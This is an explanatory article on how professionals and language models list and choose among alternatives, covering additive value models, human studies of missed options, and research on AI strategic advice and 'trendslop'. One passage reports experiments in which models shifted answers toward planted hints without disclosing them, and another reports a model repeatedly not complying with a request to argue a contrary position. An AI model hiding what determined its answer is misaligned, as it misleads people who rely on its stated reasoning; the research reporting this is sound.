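# AI systems and the choice among alternatives in professional analysis

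## What an analysis of alternatives contains

An analysis of alternatives compares the courses of action open to someone making a decision. It is usually written down and usually ends in a recommendation. Consultants prepare these analyses for boards, civil servants for ministers, doctors for patients choosing between treatments, and lawyers for clients deciding whether to settle or go to trial. Decision analysis is the study of how to prepare them well. Many of these professionals now draft their recommendations with a language model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which is an AI system trained on text to write answers to written requests.

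Such a draft can be well written and have correct calculations but still omit the best course of action. Understanding how this happens requires breaking a recommendation into its parts.

### From the question to the choice

Manuals divide an analysis of alternatives into steps in different ways. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written mainly for the British public sector, has about a dozen steps in four blocks. Six steps are enough here: setting the question, stating the objectives, listing the alternatives, predicting the consequences, weighting the objectives, and choosing. In practice, analysts go back and forth between them.

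The way a question is framed determines which alternatives are considered. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, Ralph Keeney describes a decision frame as the alternatives open to the decision maker and the objectives that matter enough to drive the decision, and says the two should match. If a clinic manager wants to shorten patients' waits but asks only which scheduling package to buy, the option of hiring a nurse is ruled out before the analysis starts. Asking how to shorten waits would keep that option open. More generally, Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015) argue in *Option generation in decision making* that too narrow a view of the problem can keep promising options from being evaluated.

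Objectives come in two kinds, and confusing them causes problems later. A fundamental objective is something the decision maker wants for its own sake, such as shorter waits for patients. A means objective, such as faster scheduling, matters only because it serves a fundamental one. Asking "why?" repeatedly usually separates the two. A clinic wants faster scheduling so that patients wait less, and it has no further reason for wanting shorter waits. The same objective can be a means for one person and fundamental for another. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) gives the example of learning, which some students value as a means to a higher salary and others as an end in itself.

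Means objectives are useful for thinking up alternatives, but they do not belong in the scoring. *Asset Management*, a JPT article for petroleum engineers, uses a pipeline as an example. Fewer accidents lead to fewer deaths, less environmental damage and more uptime, and more uptime lowers repair costs and raises revenue. An analyst who scores accidents and deaths separately counts the same harm twice. The clinic would make this mistake if it added "faster scheduling" to its objectives alongside shorter waits, because it would then credit the scheduling software twice for the same benefit.

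An alternative, or option, is any course of action the decision maker could take, including doing nothing. The option list is the set of alternatives the analysis names, and it is nearly always shorter than the set that exists. Coverage is the share of relevant alternatives that the list captures or, across many decisions, the share of cases in which the list includes at least one good alternative. An omission is a relevant alternative, objective or risk that the analysis does not mention. Most people list alternatives first and think about objectives afterwards. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Keeney calls this order backward because alternatives matter only as ways of achieving what someone values.

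The analyst then predicts how each alternative would perform on each objective. The Government Analysis Function wants these predictions to rest on objective evidence or, failing that, on the judgement of subject experts who set aside their own preferences. Assumptions tend to enter at this step. An assumption is a premise that the recommendation depends on but that the requester has neither stated nor supported, such as that the clinic could find a nurse to hire this year.

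Weights then record how much one objective counts against the others, and selection is the choice of one alternative from the option list.

### The additive value model

Decision analysts usually combine the last steps in a formula. For an alternative *a*,

V(a) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(a)

where vᵢ(a) is the score of *a* on objective *i*, wᵢ is the weight of that objective, and the weights add up to 1. Multiply each score by its weight, add the products, and the alternative with the highest total wins.

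Suppose a clinic wants shorter waits and also cares about cost and staff workload. It weights waiting time at 0.5, cost at 0.3 and workload at 0.2. Scores run from 0, the worst level the clinic would consider, to 1, the best, so a high score on cost means a low cost. The manager lists three alternatives, but nobody thinks of a fourth, which is to call patients to remind them of their appointments.

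| Alternative | Waiting time | Cost | Workload | Total | Total with the weights on waiting time and cost swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a nurse | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Longer hours | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Scheduling software | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Reminder calls (not listed) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The nurse scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.62, the highest total on the list, so the clinic hires the nurse. The clinic made no error in selection, but it lost 0.09 through coverage because its list left out a higher-scoring option. Rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal this loss. Reminder calls also beat the software on all three objectives, which analysts call dominance, so no choice of weights could have put the software ahead.

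If the weights on waiting time and cost are swapped, software scores highest among the listed options, 0.57 to 0.50, though no fact about the clinic has changed. With workload held at 0.2, the ranking switches when waiting time and cost each weigh 0.4. A manager who cannot say whether waiting time should weigh more or less than 0.4 does not yet have a reason to prefer the nurse to the software. The result for reminder calls is less sensitive to the weights, since they stay ahead until waiting time weighs more than 0.6.

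Even small changes in the weights can change which option ranks first. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the British Treasury's manual on appraising public spending, gives a worked example in which one option leads another by 85 to 78.5 under weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 percent. Changing the weights to 20, 60, 10 and 10 percent puts the second option ahead, 83 to 82.5. Testing such changes is called sensitivity analysis, and without it the reader can't tell whether a small change in the weights would reverse the recommendation.

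An objective's weight should reflect how much the alternatives differ on it, and weights are easy to get wrong if the analyst asks only how important each objective is. The Treasury supplement gives the example of buying a family car. Everybody rates safety as highly important, but if all the cars under review are about equally safe, safety does not help to choose between them and should carry little weight. The accepted remedy is swing weighting. The analyst asks how much it would matter to go from the worst level to the best on each objective, gives the most valuable swing 100, and rates the others against it. On this reading, the clinic's weights of 0.5 and 0.2 mean that the full swing in waiting time is worth two and a half times the full swing in workload. A table of weights has no definite meaning unless it also gives the ranges behind them.

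Adding up weighted scores is legitimate only if the rate at which someone would trade one objective for another does not depend on the level of a third, a condition the Government Analysis Function calls mutual preferential independence. The condition fails if the clinic would pay a lot for shorter waits while its staff are coping, but much less once they are exhausted and starting to resign. When it fails, people in meetings usually answer questions about trade-offs with "it depends". The Government Analysis Function's guide also keeps cost out of the weights, totalling the benefits first and then comparing them with cost. When public money is at stake, British policy confines the method to long lists of options. The clinic example includes cost among the weighted objectives to keep the arithmetic short.

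The formula uses only consequences and weights, so the choice should not depend on the order in which the options are listed or on how the decision is worded. If reordering the list alone changes the choice, that is an order effect. An analyst who recommends the nurse under one wording and the software under another, when the facts are the same, shows a framing effect.

### How much people leave out

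It would be unfair to compare a language model's list of options with a complete one, since people don't produce complete lists either. Bond and colleagues measured how incomplete people's lists of objectives are. In their first study, 84 full-time MBA students imagined that they were still choosing a school for their MBA, a decision they had all already made. Each student wrote down every relevant objective that came to mind. Each then ticked the objectives that mattered personally on a master list of 28, matched them to the ones already written down, and ranked the ten most important.

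Sixty-two students completed the task correctly. On average, they had come up with 6.0 of the objectives they ticked and recognized another 7.6 only when they saw the master list. Seventy-one percent of the students had left out at least one of their own top five objectives, and 10% had left out the most important one.

The figure of 7.6 may be inflated, because people can easily tick items on a printed list that don't matter to them. The 71% is less open to this doubt, because ranking makes people choose. In a second study, with 70 usable respondents, the researchers waited a week before asking for the ranking, so that students would have trouble remembering which objectives were their own. The share missing one of their top five rose to 79%. More time doesn't seem to solve the problem. In the third study, students looking for a summer internship had a week to think, with a reminder halfway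 through. The 28 who finished still produced only 6.8 objectives on average, and recognized another 7.9 that they hadn't produced. They rated the recognized ones 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for their own and 2.9 for a decoy objective that the researchers had planted.

The classic work on alternatives, as opposed to objectives, is by the psychologist Charles Gettys and colleagues at the University of Oklahoma. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) summarizes several years of it for the US Office of Naval Research, and *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987) reports the research in a journal. Students played representatives on a committee dealing with the university's parking shortage. They had unlimited time and were told to write down any action that occurred to them, good or bad. The researchers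 pooled the answers into a tree of distinct ideas, and other participants rated how good each one was.

The typical student listed 11.2 actions, of which two or three were good enough to be serious candidates, while the pooled tree held at least 25 that good. Nearly two in three students proposed a multistorey car park, an idea the student newspaper was publicizing at the time. Only 7% proposed the highest-rated action, improving the trolley and local transit systems. In a follow-up, paying students for good ideas made almost no difference. Students also underestimated how many good solutions they had missed, with median guesses between 2.5 and 3. Gettys compares the problem to high blood pressure, which patients do not feel, and traces both failures to memory, where a search that misses an option also gives no sign that the option exists.

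Some people think of many more options than others. *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* (Engelmann and Gettys, 1983) asked 12 graduate students and 12 undergraduates how a penniless foreign student without a work permit could get by, a problem on which neither group was expert. The graduates produced 213 actions to the undergraduates' 127, and covered more of the main types of solution, 5.0 against 3.2 on average. They also scored nearly twice as high on a test of divergent thinking that asks for unusual uses of common objects. The paper attributes their advantage to that ability rather than to expertise, though the explanation is tentative because the groups were small. It is harder to dispute the paper's warning that even an expert with good judgement can choose no better than the best option they have thought of.

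More recent research in psychology suggests why the misses follow a pattern. Zhang, Oikarinen and Cushman (2025) propose that an action comes to mind quickly if past experience has given it a high value, and otherwise tends to escape consideration even when it is the right one. Morris and colleagues suggest that remembered values supply a few candidates with little effort, and slower, more careful thought picks among them. This process works well in familiar situations but sometimes misses the best option in unusual ones, which are presumably the cases where people ask for a written analysis.

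### How a language model arrives at a recommendation

A language model has no separate stage for any of the six steps unless someone builds one in. It uses the request and the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, adds one to the text, and repeats. Those probabilities are set by training on a very large amount of text, then adjusted by further training that rewards answers people or automatic graders prefer. Many current models also write out some reasoning before the answer. The list of options is part of the text produced this way. It ends when the model computes a high enough probability of ending it, whether or not the model has compared the list with all the alternatives it could have described. A model that leaves reminder calls out of the clinic's draft may write a competent page about them when asked, much as the MBA students recognized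 objectives that they had not produced.

The reasons given in the draft may also not be the ones that settled the choice. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers inserted text hinting at a particular answer. The models' answers shifted toward the hint, but their written reasoning did not mention it. According to work from 2025 cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), reasoning models disclosed the hints they had used in only 1 to 20% of cases. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports large differences between models on tasks that required them to stay faithful to a source. In 65.1% of its reasoning traces on one class of sources, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's main failure was to depart from the source without saying so, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed faithful in 81.3% of its traces.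 GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both date from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

There is also some evidence that models can describe the weights behind their decisions. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained models to choose between options, such as two condominiums, by giving each attribute a set weight. It confirmed from their choices that the models had absorbed those weights, then asked them how heavily they were weighting each attribute, and they could say. The researchers could check these reports against weights estimated from many choices. A reader of a single draft has only one choice and the explanation that came with it, so can't check the explanation in the same way.

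## The case that AI systems generate and judge options well

Optimists hold that language models already list and rank alternatives about as well as trained people, at very little cost. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) is an early statement of this view. The researchers imagine a company that uses a model to write and assess hundreds of product ideas, which would cost too much with human analysts, and leaves its managers to choose among the best few. They add that staff may hold back when asked to criticize a chief executive's plan for fear of giving offense, while a model has no such fear. When they gave GPT-4 an imaginary plan for a business school with a billion-dollar gift, it produced 15 objections. They think that good appraisal and advice, which used to come from a small group of very busy people, may stop being a bottleneck.

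### Writing business plans and scoring them

Csaszar and colleagues tested how well GPT-3.5 writes business plans, using applications to a European start-up accelerator that gave each company it admitted 30,000 euros, office space and advice. They randomly selected ten complete applications in English, five that the accelerator had accepted and five that it had rejected. Each application described a problem, a solution, a market and a plan for reaching customers. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 only the entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest. They also used a model to correct the spelling and grammar of the entrepreneurs' own plans, so that clean prose would not give the AI versions an advantage. In February 2024, 250 Americans with investing experience each rated one randomly chosen version of each of the ten plans, without knowing who had written it.

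GPT-3.5's plans scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on average than the entrepreneurs' plans, which is a small difference. Raters recommended 57% of the entrepreneurs' plans for admission and about 62% of the AI's. The AI's advantage in scores came entirely from the weaker half of the sample, where it led by 0.29 standard deviations against plans the accelerator had rejected. It had no lead over the plans the accelerator had accepted. Matching those plans is still impressive for a model far weaker than those of late 2026. But ten businesses are a small sample however many people rate them, and the entrepreneurs had already found a problem worth solving.

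The researchers tested ranking on 138 plans from a start-up competition at a business school. Three to five venture capitalists and other investors had scored each plan, and GPT-3.5 scored them on the same ten-part form. The correlation between the model's average scores and the judges' was 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

The 0.52 correlation should be judged against how closely investors agree with each other, which is not very closely. A preprint of the paper by Csaszar and colleagues reports a correlation of 0.25 between individual investors, and 0.51 between the model's average score and the investors' average. That comparison overstates the model's advantage, because an average contains less noise than a single score. If any two investors correlate at 0.25, the standard formula for averages implies that one extra investor would correlate at about 0.38 with the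 average of a panel of four, and a second panel of four at about 0.57. GPT-3.5, averaged over three runs, falls between the two. Its scores matched the investors' most closely on financials, at 0.57, and least closely on how innovative the idea was, at 0.21.

### What pooling fixes

Averages can also hide how erratic individual judgements are. *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) used two sets of 60 business models, one written by AI and one that people had entered in a competition. Language models from five companies compared pairs of businesses within each industry and picked the one more likely to succeed. According to *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, when the two businesses swapped places, GPT-4 Turbo picked the same winner 80.9% of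 the time on the first set, and Claude 2 only 42.2%. On the second set, GPT-3.5 did so 29.9% of the time. Tossing a coin would give 50%, so figures well below that indicate an order effect, meaning that position often decided the answer.

Pooling judgements across language models, prompts and assigned roles such as "investor" gave a much better result. The pooled scores correlated at about 0.67 with those of human experts in both sets. They were less reliable for picking a single winner, as a recommendation requires. The pooled favourite was the experts' favourite in five of ten industries in the first set and four of ten in the second. People without expertise chose the experts' favourite in two of the ten industries in the first set. If each industry had six businesses, guessing would pick the experts' favourite in one or two of the ten.

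Some arithmetic shows why pooling helps and where it stops. Suppose the clinic manager asks a model, many times over, how many days a scheduling package would take off the average wait. Each answer's error has two parts. One is a bias, *b*, which is the same in every answer. The other is random, differs from answer to answer, and has a standard deviation of *s*. Averaging N answers leaves the bias alone, because the average of N copies of *b* is *b*. The random parts are too high in some answers and too low in others, so they partly cancel, and their variance falls from s² to s²/N. The expected squared error of the average is therefore

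b² + s²/N

If answers have a bias of 3 days and a standard deviation of 4 days, a single answer has an expected squared error of 9 + 16 = 25, so it is typically off by 5 days. Averaging 16 answers reduces the expected squared error to 9 + 1 = 10, which corresponds to a typical error of about 3.2 days. The average of a million answers would still be off by about 3 days because averaging doesn't remove the bias. Without the bias, the average of 16 answers would typically be off by only 1 day.

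Order effects are biases too, but a researcher can cancel them by showing each pair in both orders, so that each option appears once in the favoured position. A bias towards fashionable ideas favours the same option in both orders, so it remains when the results are pooled. Adding other language models removes this bias only if they do not share it.

On some tasks, answers from AI models share much of their error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that required a rough estimate of a quantity. Averaging 30 answers from the same model cut its error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the cut would have been 74 to 79%. Three rounds of debate between copies of a model removed 93% of their disagreement but did not reduce the shared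 error, so a consensus reached this way is little evidence of accuracy. Mixing five different models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams made up of a single model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. These were small open models, and the largest commercial ones may behave differently.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

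Combining several models' forecasts works better when each model is weighted by its past record than when all count equally. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Formulas that set each model's weight from earlier questions beat every individual model and every simple average. But these formulas require similar past questions with known answers, which a clinic deciding whether to hire a nurse or buy a scheduling package rarely has.

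Douven also found that the lead of the large commercial models over small ones shrank from 35.8% to 8.9% on questions settled after all the models' training had ended, so some of the large models' apparent foresight was probably recall of training data. A convincing test of judgement must therefore use questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

### Forecasting which ventures would raise money

The optimists' strongest evidence comes from predictions made before the outcomes were known. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) studied 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. Every project launched after the models' training ended, and the researchers deposited all the predictions in a public archive before the results came in. Models and people worked from the same anonymous summaries of about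 500 words, which left out how much each project had raised so far.

Nineteen language models each compared 30 projects in pairs, judging every pair in both orders, for 870 comparisons per model. Each model's ranking was based on how many comparisons each project won. The researchers split the same 870 comparisons among 346 managers recruited online, who did three each, and combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training also ranked all 30 projects, working on paper and on camera, without AI.

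| Who ranked the projects | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest of the three investors | 0.04 | 52% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% |

The paper's introduction gives the best investor's score as roughly 60% of pairs, but the 67% reported in its results fits the correlation better. Gemini's lead over the managers is statistically solid (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063). Three people are also too few to represent a profession.

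Investors care more about finding the biggest winners than about ranking the rest, and the managers did well at finding them. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the true top five. The best investor's five raised 50% as much, and eleven of the models picked fives that raised more than 83% as much. However, this measure depends heavily on two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner. Together they raised 78% of the top five's total, so anyone who ranked both near the top scored well.

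In the published list of projects, 17 of the 30 were apps, software or websites, and together they raised less than 5% of the money. One simple rule would be always choosing the project from the other categories, nearly all of them physical products, and tossing a coin when both projects are of the same kind. This would have put about 69% of pairs in the right order, slightly more than the best investor did. The rule benefits from hindsight, but a regular Kickstarter backer might well have guessed it. The investors may have lost to Gemini partly because they did not know the site, rather than because they judge ventures badly. Gemini's 79% is still well above the rule's 69%.

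Pooling rankings did not clearly improve on Gemini's alone. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. Combining Gemini with GPT-5 Mini raised it to 0.77, a gain within the range of chance, and every larger group did worse than Gemini alone. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which having a human check a better machine's work makes the result worse. Yet nobody knew beforehand that Gemini would come first. When the researchers repeated the test on 26 more projects, with models only, the models' standings in the two rounds had a correlation of about 0.54. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models stayed among the strongest, but a company that chose one model based on 30 past cases would take a risk that pooling reduces.

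### Proposing options as well as choosing them

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) required participants to think up options in AI research, choose among them and learn from the results, whereas the tournament supplied the options. Each of its eight tasks set a goal, such as getting the best performance out of a small model by choosing its training data. The participant, human or AI, described an experiment in words. A separate AI coder ran it and reported back, and the participant then designed the next one, up to a limit of 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. Scores were based on a measured outcome and did not depend on a judge's opinion.

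The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in 2026, used computing time for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Being twice as efficient means reaching the same score with half the computing time. An average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

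This is good evidence that a current model can propose useful options in a technical field, though the setting favored the model because the researchers supplied the problem and every experiment produced a clear score. When they hid the scoring method from an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, in a variant of four of the tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant, and 0.54 may understate the model because the experts in the comparison still had their scores. Even so, most professional analysis is more like the variant. The clinic will not learn its score before it decides, and it can't test the decision by hiring a nurse forty times.

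Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions from AI participants by originality, and none contained a component new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, and most of them combined published techniques. Opus 5.5 was therefore efficient at searching the same kinds of known techniques as the experts, which is often all a client wants. The experts still read results more carefully. The strongest of them measured how much a score varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check.

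### How far the results reach

Most of this evidence concerns choosing from a given list of options. A model could get all 870 Kickstarter comparisons right without showing that it can write a good list itself. In the clinic example, a model that chose perfectly from the list would still miss the reminder calls. The accelerator study did ask for proposals, but only one plan per problem, and it never checked which better plans were missing.

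Two of the studies also give models higher scores for agreeing with judges, so a mistaken belief shared by experts and models raises the score without improving the choice. The Kickstarter tournament avoids this problem by measuring the money actually raised, but money raised in a few weeks is one narrow outcome that does not show whether the product worked or the company survived. The tournament also had a single objective, so the models never had to weigh one objective against another.

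Csaszar and colleagues, who are among the optimists, accept that the tournament tested only evaluation, and they leave open whether sceptics are right that strategy depends on new theories about how a market works. Their practical claim is about early screening, such as a venture fund sorting pitches or a company sorting acquisition targets. These organisations get their options from outside and have more than their staff can read, so most of the work is ranking. The alternative to the model is a person whose rankings, on this evidence, may be barely better than chance. Csaszar and colleagues think people are most useful before the evaluation, when framing the question and gathering information, and after it, when acting on the forecast. They also count the model's written reasoning as an advantage, because colleagues can inspect and challenge it. That advantage is smaller if the reasoning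 omits what determined the answer, as it did in the experiments with planted hints.

Optimists can point out that the students facing the parking problem missed most of the good actions, while a model will list 50 more actions on request at almost no cost. They can also point to Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, in which the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Progress is uneven, though, and in one business simulation the leading models of mid-to-late 2025 did worse than their predecessors. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a 2026 special issue of a strategy journal, is hopeful about the technology but says the field still lacks clear methods for getting value out of it.

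More options help only if some differ in kind. In their 2024 preprint, Csaszar and colleagues expected the models of that time to match typical competition entries but produce nothing groundbreaking, because their ideas would cluster in areas that the training text covers well. They warned that firms relying on such models might converge on familiar but mediocre strategies.

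## The case that AI systems return the popular answer

Sceptics think this convergence is already happening. In their view, a language model recommends whatever is well regarded in its training text and adapts it only loosely to the client's situation. A clinic that asked how to shorten its waiting times would get the remedy currently popular among people who write about clinics, with the clinic's name and figures filled in.

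Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina, who study business strategy and technology, called such advice "trendslop" in a March 2026 Harvard Business Review article. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Levina compares the models to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant" who repeats popular ideas without working out what suits the firm.

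### Seven models and seven choices

The researchers posed seven choices, each between two broad strategies. A company had to decide whether to explore new business or exploit what it already does well, centralize or decentralize, plan for the short or long term, and compete or collaborate with other firms. It also had to decide whether to change radically or in small steps, differentiate its products or sell a standard product cheaply, and automate jobs or use technology to augment the people doing them.

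Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that researchers put these choices to seven models, including GPT-5 (August 2025), Claude, Gemini and Grok, in 15,000 simulations. The company in the scenario varied from a start-up to a conglomerate, and the request varied from an open question to an instruction to set out the pros and cons. If the models were basing their choices on these details, the choices should have varied too.

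The University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting* reports that the models mostly gave the same advice. Almost all told companies to differentiate, and they nearly always preferred augmenting workers to automating their jobs. They also favored the long term, even when a company's survival might depend on short-term measures. The models differed noticeably only on whether to explore or exploit, with ChatGPT leaning toward exploring and others toward exploiting. When they were not forced to choose, the models often recommended both strategies at once. Strategy textbooks warn against this because a company that tries to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive may end up as neither.

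Describing the company in detail changed the recommendations only modestly, by about 11% according to The Weekly AI Marketing Brief, a newsletter. That figure is secondhand and hard to interpret without knowing how often the added details should have changed the answer. Being a start-up or a conglomerate, for example, rarely determines whether a company should differentiate. A better test would change one decisive fact, such as whether the company has six weeks of cash left or six years, and then ask about the short term and the long term.

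The researchers attribute the lean to the training text, where "augmentation" and "collaboration" usually appear in approving passages and "commodification" and "hierarchy" in disapproving ones. This explanation also shows a weakness in the test. "Commodification" was the researchers' own label for the alternative to differentiation, and few chief executives would choose it under that name. The strategy professor Michael Porter calls a similar approach "cost leadership", which sounds more appealing. Asking for pros and cons leaves the loaded label in place, so some of the lean may be a framing effect that would shrink under a neutral description.

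### Whether the lean is a mistake

None of the seven choices has a known right answer, so a consistent preference is not necessarily an error. It may even be sound on average. Suppose ten clinics ask whether to hire a nurse or buy scheduling software, and hiring is the better choice for seven of them. A model that always recommends hiring will be right seven times, while an adviser who studies each clinic but reads the evidence correctly only 60% of the time will be right about six times.

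But the model will be wrong about the other three clinics however often their managers ask, and its answer doesn't help a manager tell which group the clinic belongs to. The manager could have had the same advice without describing the clinic. Advice that never changes with context is always right only if one strategy is best everywhere, and differentiation plainly isn't, since Aldi and Ryanair grew large by charging low prices.

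The tendency to return the popular answer does more harm when firms compete. Felin and Holweg (2024) point out in *Theory Is All You Need* that if every firm has the same prediction tools, the results are likely to be alike, but a strategy creates new value only if rivals do not foresee it. Advice that is good for one company may therefore lose its value once its competitors get it too. This matters less in medicine and much of public policy. For example, two clinics can both adopt reminder calls without making each other's patients wait longer.

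### Tests with other designs

In a small replication, context affected the models' answers much more. *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order* (2026) reports a pilot of 240 runs with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, models from 2024 and 2025. The pilot tested four of the strategic choices with three versions of each prompt: a generic one, one describing a specific organization, and one instructing the model to argue against its usual choice.

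When the prompt described the organization, GPT-4o completely reversed its recommendation. It also gave a direct recommendation in 98% of runs, compared with 72% under the generic prompt. Claude Sonnet was about equally sensitive to context. Under the third prompt, Claude failed to comply in 75% of runs and GPT-4o in 27.5%. Claude kept returning to collaboration even when told to argue for aggressive competition. The paper attributes this to values instilled by reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards preferred answers. If that is correct, word frequencies in the training text are only part of the explanation.

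The pilot had only about ten runs for each combination of model, choice and prompt, and repeating a prompt does not add a new case, so the pilot is too small to show how often context changes a recommendation. It does show that context can change one, which rules out the strongest form of the sceptics' claim, at least for these two models.

Choi's *Exploring Bias and Flexibility in LLM Strategic Decision-Making* tested models on six scenarios based on the history of the carmaker Tesla, with the company's name either given or hidden. The models favored technology leadership too heavily overall, and naming the company changed which strategy they chose. A company's name can help a model draw on useful facts, but it can also lead the model to repeat the familiar story of what the company did. These effects are hard to separate in a Tesla scenario because so much of the company's history is in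 the training text.

To show an error rather than a lean, a test needs a question with a provably best answer. The newsvendor problem, a standard exercise in operations research, is one. Someone must decide how much stock to order before knowing the demand. Suppose a clinic pays $10 for each dose of a seasonal vaccine, charges $40, and throws away any doses left over. One more dose earns $30 if a patient wants it and loses $10 if nobody does. If F(q) is the probability that demand is no more than q doses, ordering more pays until

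30 × (1 − F(q)) = 10 × F(q)

which gives F(q) = 0.75. If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the clinic should order 75 doses. If each dose cost $30, the same reasoning would give 25.

People typically order too few in the first case and too many in the second, drifting toward the average demand of 50. *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) found that language models consistently repeated this mistake. The models also chased demand more than people do, mistakenly adjusting the next order toward the latest sales even when those sales carry no information about the future.

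These results are also hard to explain by popularity alone. The formula is in every operations textbook, so the training text contains both the correct method and many examples of people getting it wrong. Knowing which is more common would not have let anyone predict which the models would follow. Liu and colleagues recommend structured prompts that give the model rules to apply. They also found that models built for efficiency sometimes did better than more complex ones.

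### The argument from training text

*Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) makes the fullest theoretical case for expecting popular answers. A model learns common patterns of words faster and more firmly than rare ones, so it gives common continuations high probabilities when it writes. McBride uses "mean" as a loose metaphor, claiming that models put into words the center of gravity of what people have written on a subject.

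The way a program picks words can strengthen this tendency. In a common method called nucleus sampling, the program ranks possible next words by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, and discards the rest. Suppose the clinic's draft is about to name an option, and the probabilities are 0.60 for the nurse, 0.25 for software, 0.12 for longer hours and 0.03 for reminder calls. If the threshold is 0.95, the program keeps only the first three options, so reminder calls cannot come up at this point however many times the manager runs the request. Without the cut-off, they would have about a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of coming up at least once in 50 runs.

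The example exaggerates the problem for a full list, because once a draft has named the first three options, a fourth becomes more likely. The argument also has a gap, because the probabilities depend on the request. A model that made full use of the clinic's details would produce what people usually recommend for similar clinics, which may be excellent advice. The theory predicts a poor fit only if the model makes weak use of those details. Experiments can test whether it does, but so far the large study and the small pilot have produced different results.

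McBride also relies on 2023 tests in which models could decode text whose letters had been shifted 13 places along the alphabet, but failed with shifts of 2 or 8. The rule is the same, but the 13-place shift is a more common puzzle. Models also recalled 99% of the birthdays of very famous people and about 23% of those of obscure ones. These results fit the theory well, but the cipher failures are out of date. AFP reported in *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 2026) that people using general-purpose models had solved dozens of historical ciphers. Obscure facts may still be a problem for a client whose competitors or local market seldom appear in print.

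McBride ranks the tasks of strategy from easy to hard and considers models competent at most of them, including summarizing evidence, applying standard frameworks and suggesting simple strategies. If asked how a maker of home fitness equipment could keep its customers, a model might reasonably propose a loyalty program or a longer warranty. Suggesting reminder calls would also be an easy task, since many clinics already use them. But McBride argues that models cannot come up with a new idea that contradicts what nearly everyone believes.

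Felin and Holweg reach a similar conclusion by asking where new evidence comes from. They imagine a language model trained in 1633 on everything written by then. Almost all the astronomy in its training data would place the Earth at the center of the universe, so its answers would contradict Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the sun. The model would have no way to detect that the majority was wrong.

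Their longer example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and concluded that a flying machine was impossible. The Wright brothers looked at the same birds, asked how they stayed up and turned, and worked out a causal theory of flight with three problems to solve: lift, propulsion and steering. They used the theory to decide what to measure. Because the measurements they needed did not exist, they built a wind tunnel and tested different wing shapes, and found that the published figures overstated lift.

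The clinic offers a smaller example. Past data may show that clinics with more nurses have shorter waits. A manager who suspects that missed appointments are the real cause of long waits can phone patients for two weeks and see whether waits get shorter, which creates evidence that no training text contains. A model can't phone the patients unless someone gives it the means, but it can suggest the trial, and Felin and Holweg don't show that it would fail to do so.

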